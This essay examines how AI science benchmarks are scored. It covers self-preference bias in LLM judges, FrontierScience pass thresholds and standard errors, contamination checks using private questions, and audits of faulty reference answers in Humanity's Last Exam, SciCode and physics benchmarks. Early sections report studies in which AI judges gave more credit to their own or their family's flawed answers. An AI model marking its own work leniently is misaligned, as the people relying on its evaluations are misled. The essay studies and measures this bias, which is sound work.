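Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested twelve models as judges. They measured how often each judge gave credit for an item that an answer had failed, and compared the rate for its own answers with the rate for answers from unrelated models. On a programming benchmark, where tests had already established whether the code worked, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But when code had failed an item, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to give credit if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. A plausible reason is that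 a model that overlooks a bug when writing code will often overlook it again when marking.

The effect was smaller on HealthBench, the test of health advice, which has more subjective criteria and is closer to FrontierScience in form. GPT-5's ratio there was 1.54, and it scored itself about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did. Some other models had ratios below 1, so favouritism is not universal. Using a panel reduced the bias but did not remove it. On a test of following instructions, more reasoning effort did not help.

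Hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer does little to stop AI judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and favoured models from its family by about the same amount. Revealing the names reduced the effect by about 8%. Removing the rubric left it in place for seven of the eight judges. This suggests that judges respond to the content or style of an answer, not just to a familiar name.

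GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is the standard judge in FrontierPhysics. To test for favouritism in judging physics research, You et al. had Claude Opus 5.5 re-mark the same runs, including its own.

| Runs by | Judge | Runs passed | Average rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (168 runs) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 83.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (168 runs) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 84.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (166 runs) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 37 | 83.6% |
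| Claude Opus 5.5 (166 runs) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 87.7% |

The judges graded the OpenAI runs almost identically, but Opus 5.5 passed seven more of its own runs than Sol did, raising its pass rate from 22.3% to 26.5%. You and colleagues interpret this as leniency towards its own family. Sol could instead be too harsh on Claude's work. Only expert marking of the disputed runs could settle which judge was right. Sol showed no sign of favouring GPT-6 Astra, since it passed one fewer of that model's runs than Opus 5.5 did.

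In the benchmark's defence, the two judges agreed on 48 of the 53 GPT-6 Astra runs and 58 of the 67 Opus 5.5 runs where the judge could affect the outcome. The other runs had already failed the program's numerical checks. Opus 5.5 also had the highest pass rate in the main results, even though an OpenAI model was the judge.

FrontierScience-Research has no such program, so GPT-5 grades every answer. A bias of 4 points would not explain a large gap between two models, but it could easily change the order of models with close scores. Wang and colleagues were surprised that GPT-5 outscored the newer GPT-5.1 on the Research set and tied with GPT-5.2. Self-preference, chance, or a real difference between the models could produce this pattern. Grading the same answers with another company's model would help distinguish these explanations.

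Using several judges does not guarantee neutrality. All four SpatialBench-Long judges came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and runs by those companies' models had the highest average rubric scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, tied for the most correct conclusions but averaged only 46.5% of the rubric points, compared with about 63% for GPT-5.5. The judges may have preferred a familiar style of working. But when Diks and colleagues read a selection of the runs, they found that OpenAI and Anthropic agents often did well on most of the analysis and then failed at the final decision. Such runs would deserve a high rubric score.

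### Good papers are only half the test

In FrontierPhysics, the scientists' own papers averaged 96.2%, which is reassuring about both the judge and the rubrics, because a judge that could not recognise good physics would probably have given much lower marks. But a judge that gave full marks to everything would have averaged 100%, so a high average doesn't show that the judge rejects bad work. Testing that would require giving it papers with known faults, as Zhu did with his decoys.

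The 96.2% average also covers only the items for quality, not the "blockers" that a paper must satisfy to be valid. At least one blocker applied to 20 of the 36 papers, and three of those 20 failed one. Under the benchmark's normal rule, these three would have scored zero, which would have lowered the average. The physicists may have left out something essential, or the judge or rubric may have been wrong.

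### Changing the judge

A score on FrontierScience-Research depends on the judge as well as the model being tested. Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of AI tests, includes a version of the benchmark that uses OpenAI's prompts but lets the tester choose the judge. Its documentation warns testers to use the same judge for every model they compare. If one laboratory uses GPT-5 and another uses a more lenient judge, the second laboratory's models will score higher even if their answers are no better.

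In a trial run, the developers had GPT-5.2 answer 15 questions from each set three times and mark its own answers. It scored 60.0% on the Olympiad questions, compared with the 77.1% that OpenAI reported with GPT-5 as judge. The small sample or the change of judge could explain the difference, and the published scores are not enough to separate the two effects.

Inspect Evals and OpenAI report results on the Research questions differently. Inspect Evals reports the average share of rubric points, while OpenAI reports the share of answers that earned at least 7 points. Four answers with 7, 6, 6 and 6 points out of 10 would score 62.5% by the first method and 25% by the second. The closeness of GPT-5.2's two scores, 27.3% from Inspect Evals and 25.2% from OpenAI, is therefore little evidence that the two judges mark alike.

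Keeping GPT-5 as the judge would make new results comparable with OpenAI's, but only while the same version of GPT-5 remains available. If testers have to change the judge, they can have the new one mark the old answers again, as You and colleagues did, so that any difference in the scores comes from the marking. The Inspect Evals version reports only one total per answer, so testers would have to read the judges' explanations to find out which rubric items caused the difference.

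## From points to percentages: what the 77% and 25% scores mean

GPT-5.2 scored 77% on FrontierScience's Olympiad problems, based on 2,000 answers (20 per problem), and 25% on its Research tasks, based on 1,800 answers (30 per task). A Research answer needs seven points to pass, so one with 6.5 points counts the same as one with zero.

### The first results

No model beat GPT-5.2 on either set. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the Olympiad set, and GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the Research set, ahead of the newer GPT-5.1. Since no model scored above 25% on the Research set, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 51 percentage points lower there than on the Olympiad set.

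Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" reasoning effort, which makes a model think for longer, and the other reasoning models at "high". GPT-5.2's Olympiad score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% with more thinking, a much larger difference than its one-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro. However, OpenAI selected questions that its own models found hard, which biases the comparison against them.

More thinking raised GPT-5.2's score on Research from 18% to 25%, a smaller gain in points than on Olympiad, but the two scores started from very different levels. The model's odds (correct answers divided by incorrect ones) rose from 2.1 to 3.4 on Olympiad problems and from 0.22 to 0.33 on Research tasks. These are increases by factors of about 1.6 and 1.5, so in terms of odds, extra thinking helped about equally on both sets.

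Longer thinking did not help every model, although OpenAI announced that it improves accuracy. The older OpenAI model o3 scored slightly lower on Research at high effort than at medium effort, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

Models did best in chemistry on both sets. Physics came second and biology last on the Olympiad set, and the two swapped places on Research. Wang and colleagues describe performance as comparable across the subjects.

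The models' answers contained errors of reasoning or logic, misunderstandings of niche concepts, calculation errors and false statements of fact. The paper does not report how often each occurred, which matters because some are easier to fix than others. A code interpreter can prevent many calculation errors, and a web search can correct factual errors, but the models in these first results could not browse.

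### What the seven-point threshold does

Suppose a rubric has ten items worth one point each, and a model has the same chance p of earning each point, independently of the others. The chance that an answer passes is

P(7 or more) = 120p⁷(1 − p)³ + 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰.

There are 120 ways to earn exactly seven of the ten points, 45 ways to earn eight, 10 ways to earn nine and 1 way to earn all ten. If p, the chance of earning each point, is 0.5, all 1,024 combinations of earned and missed points are equally likely, and 176 of them (17%) pass.

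| Chance of earning each point | Average points | Answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 17% |
| 60% | 6 | 38% |
| 70% | 7 | 65% |
| 80% | 8 | 88% |

On these assumptions, a model that passes 25% of the time earns about 54% of the points. The pass rate also exaggerates improvements in the middle of the scale. If a model's average score rises from 5 points to 7, the score increases by 40%, but the pass rate nearly quadruples. GPT-5.2's rise from 18% to 25% would correspond to a gain of less than 0.4 points per answer.

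*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on an agent system from the company Apodex, gives both average points and pass rates for FrontierScience-Research. The system averaged 6.7 points and passed 55.0% of the tasks as a single agent, and averaged 6.9 points and passed 63.3% as a team of agents. The average rose by 0.2 points, less than half of one typical partial mark, but the headline pass rate rose by 8.3 percentage points.

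The formula predicts 57% and 62% for these averages, which is close, but this only weakly supports its assumptions. When the average is almost at the threshold, about half the answers will pass under many different assumptions.

The threshold also has a large effect on the score. A model that earns 54% of the points passes about 48% of the time with a threshold of 6, 25% with a threshold of 7 and 9% with a threshold of 8. Wang and colleagues had their writers calibrate the tasks so that 7 to 8 points represented a successful solution, so a threshold of 8 would also have been defensible. With that threshold, the best model's reported result in December 2025 might have been less than a tenth of the research tasks solved.

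### When points come in clusters

Rubric items are rarely independent. In the sample plasma task, a solver with the wrong general expression for the wave's frequency will probably also miss the points for its cold limit and temperature correction. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a model may earn nearly every point on one and hardly any on another. Both effects make very high and very low totals more common than the formula predicts.

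In the extreme case of clustering, a model earns either all ten points or none, so its pass rate equals its average share of the points. A model that averages 5 points would pass 50% of the time, instead of the 17% expected if it earned each point independently. One that averages 8 would pass 80% of the time instead of 88%. Clustering therefore raises the pass rate of models that average well below 7 points and lowers it for models that average well above 7.

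The same effect appears in a milder example. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of earning each point on half the tasks and a 30% chance on the other half. It earns 55% of the points on average, and 44% of its answers pass. If all tasks were equally hard for it, with the same average, 27% of its answers would pass.

LifeSciBench shows how strong this effect can be. GPT-Rosalind earned an average of 57.6% of the points, and the pass mark was 70%. If each task had 25 equal and independent items, it would have passed about 10% of tasks. It actually passed 36.1%, so its points must have been far more clustered in certain tasks than they would be if the items were independent.

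The true average for GPT-5.2 may therefore be much lower than the 54% estimate. In the Inspect Evals trial, GPT-5.2 earned only 27.3% of the Research points. If it averaged that on the whole set, most of its answers would have been either very good or very bad, because earning each rubric item independently at that rate would give a pass rate below 1%, far from the reported 25%. But the trial covered only 15 tasks and GPT-5.2 graded its own answers, so the result is hard to combine with OpenAI's.

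A 25% pass rate alone is consistent with an average score anywhere from 1.75 to about 7.4 points. The average would be 1.75 if every passing answer scored exactly 7 and every other answer scored zero, and about 7.4 if every passing answer scored 10 and the rest scored 6.5. Wang and colleagues mention average rubric points as another way to report results, but give only pass rates. Publishing both, as Apodex did, would take no extra work and would give readers the actual average.

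### How far chance could move the scores

Even with perfect marking, a score has some uncertainty, because a model may answer the same task differently each time and another set of 60 tasks would have been easier or harder. OpenAI ran each task repeatedly, which reduces the uncertainty from varying answers but not from the choice of tasks.

The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, combines the two:

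(standard error)² = V/60 + W/(60 × 30).

V measures how much the model's true success rate varies between tasks, and W measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same task. For a model that passes 25% of attempts, V and W add up to 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, W is zero and the standard error is 5.6 percentage points. If it has a 25% chance of solving each task, V is zero and the standard error is 1.0 points. The actual standard error is somewhere between these, and an even split between V and W gives 4.0 points.

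More attempts per task would hardly reduce the error. The 30 attempts have already made the W term small, so even a thousand would leave the even-split error at about 4.0 points. Adding tasks would reduce it, but halving it would take four times as many tasks.

At the maximum standard error, a score of 25% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 14% to 36% on research tasks of this kind. This range assumes that the 60 tasks are a random sample, but experts selected them from more than 200. For performance on these 60 tasks alone, the error from sampling tasks doesn't apply, and the 25% is accurate to about a point or two.

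Comparisons between models are more precise than these ranges suggest. All nine models took the same questions, so a set that happens to be hard will usually lower every score. The precision of a comparison depends on how much the gap between two models varies from task to task. If their success rates on a task typically differ by 30 points, sometimes in favour of one and sometimes the other, the standard error of the difference between their overall scores is about 3.9 points. An error of that size makes small leads unreliable and may explain GPT-5's surprising win over GPT-5.1. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 differed by one point on 100 Olympiad problems, so there is no good reason to rank one above the other.

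The subject results deserve even less confidence. Each subject has only 20 Research tasks, so a single task is worth 5 points and a 25% score has a standard error of up to 9.7 points. The standard error of the difference between two subjects can reach about 14 points. Because the subjects share no tasks, none of this error cancels out, as it can when models are compared on the same tasks. Even if all nine models scored lower in physics than in biology, that would not prove they are weaker at physics, because all nine faced the same 20 physics tasks, and a few unusually hard tasks or demanding rubrics could have lowered every score.

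### Is the 52-point gap a gap in ability?

The 52-point gap between 77% and 25% is too large to be due to chance, since its standard error is at most about 7 points. It is less clear what the gap measures.

Much of the press took the gap between the two scores as a measure of ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* described a "performance gap" and wrote that GPT-5.2 "crashed dramatically" on the open-ended tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* drew a similar conclusion in its headline. OpenAI was more measured, concluding that models could already support the structured reasoning parts of research but that their open-ended thinking still needed significant work.

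All of these readings attribute the gap to the type of task, but the Research tasks are also much more specialised. Olympiad problems are for gifted secondary-school students, while the Research tasks are for people with years of training in one field. An olympiad medallist would probably do worse on the plasma task than on the Lagrange point problem, but that wouldn't show that the medallist was bad at open-ended thinking. No humans took either set, so it is unclear how large a gap would be normal.

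OpenAI also influenced both scores by filtering the drafts against its own models. Replacing easy questions lowers scores even though no model has become worse. A stricter filter on the Olympiad drafts or a looser one on the Research drafts would have narrowed the gap.

The effect of the different marking is harder to assess because it could favour either set. An Olympiad answer gets no partial credit. In the chemistry problem with five unknown compounds, a model with an independent 95% chance of getting each structure right will give a fully correct answer only 77% of the time. A Research answer can miss three points and still pass. But some Research rubrics seem to require facts that the prompt does not ask for, so a good answer can fail. Wang and colleagues expect the Research set to have a lower "noise ceiling", the maximum score an excellent solver could reach given imperfect marking,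 but they do not estimate it.

The size of the gap, which many people quoted as a finding about AI, also depends on how OpenAI chose to report the Research results. If GPT-5.2 earned 54% of the points, reporting averages would have reduced the gap from 52 percentage points to 23. If it earned 27%, as in the Inspect Evals trial, the gap would still have been about 50 percentage points.

Some of the gap is still real. The best evidence comes from CritPt, where GPT-5 solved only 5.7% of the physics challenges without tools, compared with its 25% on FrontierScience-Research. Every CritPt challenge has one correct answer that a program can check, so neither rubrics nor open-endedness can explain the low score. Long, specialised problems seem to be enough on their own to cause a large drop.

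Longer thinking improved GPT-5.2's odds of success by nearly the same factor on Research as on the Olympiad set. We might expect it to help much less on Research if open-ended research required an ability that the model mostly lacked, so this result is also evidence against that explanation. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the threshold distorts the Research figures.

GPT-5.2, working without browsing, failed far more often on these specialised tasks than on olympiad-style problems, but the scores do not show that the open-ended format caused the failures. A direct test would change only the format. For example, researchers could ask models for only the first temperature correction in one version of the plasma task, and for a full analysis marked by a rubric in another. If models usually got the short version right and failed the long one, the format or its marking would be the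 cause, whereas if they failed both, the physics was too hard for them.

### Scores since December 2025

Research scores have risen a lot since the first results, but the newer ones come from different companies and were measured under different conditions. OpenAI's next results, published in *Introducing GPT-5.4* in March 2026, were 33.0% for GPT-5.4 and 36.7% for GPT-5.4 Pro, a version for the most complex tasks, compared with 25.2% for GPT-5.2. Most of the company's tests that month used "xhigh" reasoning effort, as GPT-5.2's original run had. The announcement's table separates results with and without tools for some other benchmarks but not for this one.

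Meta's Muse Spark model scored about 38% in what the company calls Contemplating mode. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, software has the model write solutions, improve them over several rounds and combine them into a final answer, and only that answer counts toward the score. Meta averaged the results of eight runs per task and used the same judge and judge prompt as OpenAI. It tested a competing system, Gemini 3.1 Deep Think, through a web interface and only once per task, so that result is much noisier.

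The 63.3% from Apodex 1.1 is the highest score in the company's own comparison, which also includes results from other developers.

| System | Research score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.2% | "xhigh" effort, no browsing, 30 attempts per task |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.0% | "xhigh" effort, tools not specified |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 36.7% | Tools not specified |
| Muse Spark | 38.0% | Several rounds of drafting and revision, 8 runs per task |
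| Seed2.1 Deep Think | 40.7% | Not specified |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 55.0% | Not specified |
| Apodex 1.1, single agent | 55.0% | Tools for search, files and code |
| Apodex 1.1, team | 63.3% | The same kinds of tools, with several agents working in parallel |

The rise from 25% to 63% is too large to be chance, but the smaller differences are less certain. Apodex's agent team may well be better than its single agent, but this test does not establish it. The results correspond to exactly 33 of 60 tasks for the single agent and 38 for the team, so the company probably ran each task once. If the team solved five tasks that the single agent failed and lost none, a split that one-sided would happen by chance about 6% of the time. If the team gained ten and lost five, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 30% of the time.

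Progress has also been uneven. *Apodex 1.1* lists GPT-5.5 at 33.9%, barely above its predecessor, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 20.0%. It lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 16.7%, while Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, a page that collects scores from other sources, lists it at 20.0%. This gap of two tasks is unremarkable, but it shows that the decimal place in these scores means little.

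Much of the recent improvement seems to come from tools and harnesses. Wizwand's *Scientific Research on FrontierScience Research track* lists scores of 53.3% for EvoMaster and 18.3% for OpenClaw, two agents that both use GPT-5.4. OpenAI's own score for the model is between them. If these figures are right, the gap between the two agents is 35 points, far more than the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The harness may not explain the whole gap, since the runs may have differed in other ways, such as the judge.

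Small models can also benefit from working as a team. The 35-billion-parameter version of Apodex 1.1 scored 45.0% as a single agent with tools and 51.7% as a team. Its predecessor, Apodex 1.0 mini, scored 25.0% in the single-agent setting, so training also made a large difference.

Web search changes what the Research set measures. A model without browsing has to supply details such as the reagents in the phthalocyanine rubric from its training, but an agent can look for the study that reported them. Apodex blocked websites that host benchmarks to stop its agents from finding the answers there, but this does not block the scientific papers on which some tasks seem to be based, such as Bergman and Swager's work on maleimide polyacetylene. A score earned by finding the right paper is not comparable with GPT-5.2's 25%.

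There are fewer new results for the Olympiad set. An earlier system, Apodex-1.0-H, scored 87.4% on it and 46.7% on Research, according to Apodex. That is a gap of 41 points, compared with 52 for GPT-5.2. Some of this narrowing is inevitable, because a model that scores 77% can gain at most 23 points. The change is smaller when measured by the odds of a correct answer, which were about ten times higher on the Olympiad set than on Research for GPT-5.2 and about eight times higher for Apodex-1.0-H.

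OpenAI may be losing interest in FrontierScience. The launch tables in its *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, include GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and two biology benchmarks that involve analysing data, GeneBench and BixBench, but not FrontierScience. OpenAI did not explain the omission. Since then, models such as GPT-6 Astra have overtaken most of the systems in the table, so the best current models could probably score above 63.3% with good tools.

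### What the held-out questions could reveal

To check newer models for contamination, OpenAI has more than 400 private Olympiad questions and more than 140 private Research tasks.

Simply comparing a model's public and private scores could mislead, because experts selected the public questions as a "gold set" rather than at random, and they may be easier or harder than the rest. The solution is to also test an older model from before the questions became public in December 2025. Suppose the older model scores 25% on the public Research tasks and 20% on the private ones, while a newer model scores 60% and 40%. The private tasks were 5 points harder from the start, but the gap has grown to 20 points, which would be a warning sign that the newer model may have learned from the public questions.

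Even then, the test could miss moderate contamination. With 60 public and 140 private tasks and scores near 50%, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of up to 7.7 points, so a 10-point advantage from memorised answers would be hard to distinguish from chance. The Olympiad set is better suited to this test because, with 100 public and 400 private questions and scores near 80%, the standard error is at most about 4.5 points.

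Private questions could also help reveal whether developers have adapted a model to a benchmark without training on its questions. Apodex uses errors on benchmarks to identify weaknesses, then creates new training tasks to address them. The company does not say which benchmarks it uses. If FrontierScience were one of them, the model might improve more on the kinds of tasks in the public set than on research tasks in general. The model would still have learned something, but its public score would exaggerate how much.

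However, the comparison would not detect a model that had learned the answer from a scientific paper. The private tasks may also be based on published work, so recall of the literature would raise both scores. To detect this, testers would need altered problems like those in TPBench, or tasks based on results that appeared after the model's training ended.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor OpenAI's announcement gives scores on the private questions. At launch, those scores could have served only as a baseline, because no model had had time to train on the public set. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 results, three months later, also give only one Research score per model, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparison of public and private scores since. Other developers do not have the private questions, so nobody outside OpenAI can currently tell how much of the rise from 25% to 63% depends on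 familiarity with the test.

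## Faulty questions and wrong reference answers

Ansari and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error that may lead a benchmark to mark an answer wrong. In a model error, the model gets a sound question wrong. Grader errors are mistakes in marking, such as PHYBench's rejection of a correct rope tension. Benchmark errors are defects in the question or the reference answer, such as a missing assumption that solvers cannot infer, contradictory conditions or a wrong solution.

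One question in Humanity's Last Exam has a wrong reference answer. Two observers in different frames of reference look at four distant stars. The first sees every pair of stars the same angle apart. The second sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135° to both. The solver must find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θᵢⱼ is the angle that the second observer sees between stars i and j. The reference answer is −√2, but the fraction cannot be negative because a cosine is never greater than 1.

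To find the right answer, a solver can use a quantity that relativity makes equal for all observers:

(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)].

The quantity is 1 for the first observer, because all the angles are equal, so it must also be 1 for the second. The requested fraction is therefore (1 − cos θ₁₂)/(1 − cos θ₂₃) = 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2. GPT-5.6 Sol gave this answer and got no credit. The question's writer had the right algebra but made a mistake in the final arithmetic.

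### How selecting hard questions collects faulty ones

Any large exam will contain some faulty questions, but a common way of making benchmarks harder increases their share. Developers test draft questions on existing models and drop the ones the models solve. This removes easy questions but few faulty ones, because a model that reasons correctly will not match a wrong reference answer.

Suppose 5 of 100 drafts are faulty and the models solve 80% of the 95 sound ones. That leaves 19 sound questions and 5 faulty ones, so 21% of the survivors are faulty. If the models solve 95% of the sound drafts, fewer than 5 sound questions remain and 51% of the survivors are faulty. In general, with a share f of faulty drafts and a share s of sound drafts solved, the faulty share afterwards is

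f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − s)].

The problem therefore gets worse as the models used for filtering get better. The problem also limits scores, since a perfect solver could get only 79% on the first of these exams and 49% on the second.

The formula assumes that models always fail faulty questions. But a model can make the same mistake as the writer, or guess which of two readings the writer intended. If models matched the reference answer on 20% of the faulty drafts, the two shares would fall to 17% and 46%.

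Wang and colleagues filtered FrontierScience in this way, changing or discarding draft questions on which OpenAI's internal models did well. Rewriting a question until a model fails has much the same effect as discarding it, and each rewrite may introduce a new mistake.

FrontierScience's expert reviews help reduce this problem, but nobody has published what share of faulty questions they catch. If they caught four out of five, the 21% in the first example would drop to 5%, and the 51% in the second to 17%. Reviewers who can see the writer's solution may also accept an error in it that they would have avoided on their own. For two of the benchmarks in their audit, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution.

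Filtering against one company's models also distorts comparisons between companies. Suppose an OpenAI model and a rival each solve 80 of 100 draft questions, including 70 that both solve. If OpenAI drops every question its own model solved, 20 remain, and the two equally good models score 0% and 50% on them. The real distortion must be far smaller, since GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad set. Even so, GPT-5.2's one-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro may understate its advantage.

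### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how Humanity's Last Exam applied the same filter on a much larger scale in their paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Writers could submit a short-answer question only if every model tested failed it, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. For a multiple-choice question, one model could answer correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. The developers offered $500,000 in prizes, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author.

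Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If 5% of the attempts were faulty and all of those got through, they would make up 27% of the 13,000. This estimate is rough because some attempts were probably new versions of earlier ones.

Human reviewers then helped cut the 13,000 questions to a public set of 2,500 and a private set. The developers expected them to judge whether each question met the guidelines, not to verify each solution in full. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent a few minutes on each question.

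*About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit of that exam by FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. FutureHouse used one of its agents and some independent experts to check all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

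FutureHouse criticised a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The reference answer is oganesson, but physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms. Chemists expect it to be a solid, and some doubt that it would behave like a noble gas. Radon would be a more sensible answer, but a model that gave it would be marked wrong.

The exam's developers dispute the 29% figure. In their review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when the developers counted a question as flawed if any one expert objected, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. They argue that one reviewer can easily miss something, such as a decades-old paper that settles the question. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not find, and some multiple-choice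 questions ask only for the most plausible option.

These objections are reasonable and probably explain part of the difference. FutureHouse asked whether the literature supported an answer, while the developers passed objections between auditors, organisers and the question's author until they reached a consensus. An answer based on an unpublished experiment could fail FutureHouse's test and pass the developers'. But an author has an interest in defending a question, and nobody else can check an answer that rests on unpublished work. Even the developers' lower estimate is 15.4% for the whole public set, so if all of those answers are wrong, a perfect solver would score about 85%.

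In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. The group works at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Outside experts judged each question and answer, the group compared the answers with those of several leading models, and its own experts made the final decisions. The group kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and labelled 689 uncertain.

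This does not mean that nearly three-quarters of the answers were wrong, because some revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in marking, and the group lacked the expertise for many of the uncertain questions. In one physics question that did need a new answer, the solver has to find the binding energy of an exciton, an electron paired with the positive gap it leaves behind, at different levels. The original solution confused several energies and gave a negative value for a constant, Ry*, that must be positive. The corrected values fit the usual formula for a two-dimensional material, Ry*/(n − ½)². If the binding energy is 2 electronvolts at the first level, Ry* is 0.5 electronvolts and the binding energy at the third level is 0.08 electronvolts.

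After the revisions, the models' scores on the text-only questions rose by about 8 to 12 percentage points. On the questions whose wording or reference answer had changed, the models had originally scored between 8% and 20%, and their scores rose by 30 to 40 points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%. The models had therefore failed most of the faulty questions, so the assumption behind the 21% and 51% figures is only slightly too strong here.

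This method may be somewhat circular. A question that every model fails looks suspicious, and an expert who sees the models agree on another answer may be inclined to accept it. If that happened often, the corrected answers would favour the models. There is no sign that they favour Alibaba's own model in particular, since Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained about as much as its competitors.

### SciCode

SciCode tests whether models can write programs for scientific research. Its 80 problems are divided into steps. For each step, the model writes a function, and a program compares the function's output with stored values. A model solves a problem only if every step passes, so one faulty step in the benchmark can make the model fail the whole problem.

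In July 2026 the four best models on the public leaderboard all solved between 58% and 60% of steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol tied with its predecessor at 56%. Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *SciCode-Verified* that this plateau was mostly due to flaws in the benchmark rather than the limits of the models. They checked all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which made the grading program reject correct solutions. They dropped one problem that had no unique answer. Of the remaining 64, 58 had at least one defect that made the program reject correct solutions.

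Many of these defects were unstated conventions. One problem asks for a program that splits a matrix into two simpler ones by Householder's method, which clears the columns one at a time. The last column has nothing to clear, so the program can either stop there or carry out a final step that only flips some signs. The two resulting matrices multiply to the same product either way, but the test accepted only the version with flipped signs. Another test compared the model's output with a value that came from computer rounding errors. Recognising 78% of the defects that lowered scores took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics.

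Hu and colleagues then tested twelve models on both versions with the same software.

| | Original SciCode | SciCode-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Steps solved, range over twelve models | 45–60% | 84–98% |
| Whole problems solved, range over twelve models | 9–27% | 69–92% |
| Whole problems solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| Whole problems solved by Seed 2.1 Pro | 26.6% | 79.7% |

The corrections changed the ranking too. Seed 2.1 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, solved the most whole problems on the original version but came sixth on the corrected one.

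A correction that states a missing convention can also give the model a hint. Four of the models newly passed 164 steps, and Hu and colleagues traced all of them to documented corrections. This shows where the gains came from, but it doesn't rule out that some corrections made a step easier. The researchers also made eight tests stricter. The highest scores they report are for models given background notes written by experts. Without the notes, three leading models solved 80–83% of the steps but only 52–66% of the whole problems, so the corrected benchmark still has some hard material.

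Faults like these affect any research that uses the benchmark. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tested whether AI can find mistakes in scientific code, and used SciCode's tests to decide which code was defective. Because of the audit, it warns that some of the "defective" code may be correct. The AI auditor also objected to code that had passed the tests, and some of its objections identified contradictions in SciCode's instructions.

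### Six physics benchmarks

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a group led from Yale University, published an audit of six physics benchmarks. AI models had recently helped solve open problems in mathematics, and physicists had reported good results with the models, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 32% on CritPt and 47% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics). The group wanted to find out whether the low scores were due to the models or the benchmarks.

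For four of the benchmarks, the group ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 502 questions and collected the 250 that it failed. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, a question counted as failed only if the model got it wrong on every one of up to five attempts. On the other two of these four, the model had one attempt per question. Physics PhD students then decided the cause of each failure, aided by an AI model's preliminary review. For the remaining two benchmarks, CritPt (research-level challenges with checkable answers) and CMT-Benchmark (50 questions on condensed matter theory), specialists reviewed every question they covered, whether or not the model had failed it.

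| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | GPT-5.6 Sol before | GPT-5.6 Sol after | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202, 116 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 100, 87 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 100, 74 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100, 82 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50, 49 |
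| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70, 54 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 | | | |

Of the 308 cases, only 19 (6%) were model errors. For CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the benchmark errors include faulty questions that the model may have got right anyway, so the total may include cases that were not failures. Excluding those two benchmarks leaves 250 failures, of which 143 were benchmark errors, 95 were grader errors and 12 (5%) were model errors.

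Even the 5% figure makes the model look more reliable than it is, because on HLE-Physics and PHYBench it counts a question only if the model failed it every time. On the 116 HLE-Physics questions that remained after the audit, about one attempt in five was still wrong.

Two people independently reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on the cause of 56, which a third reviewer then settled. In 34 of those 56, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the marking, so neither blamed the model. In the other 22, they disagreed about whether the model was wrong. Even if all 22 had been decided against the model, it would have been at fault in at most 34 of the 250 failures, or 14%. The AI-written reviews are a bigger concern, because they could have led both reviewers to the same mistake.

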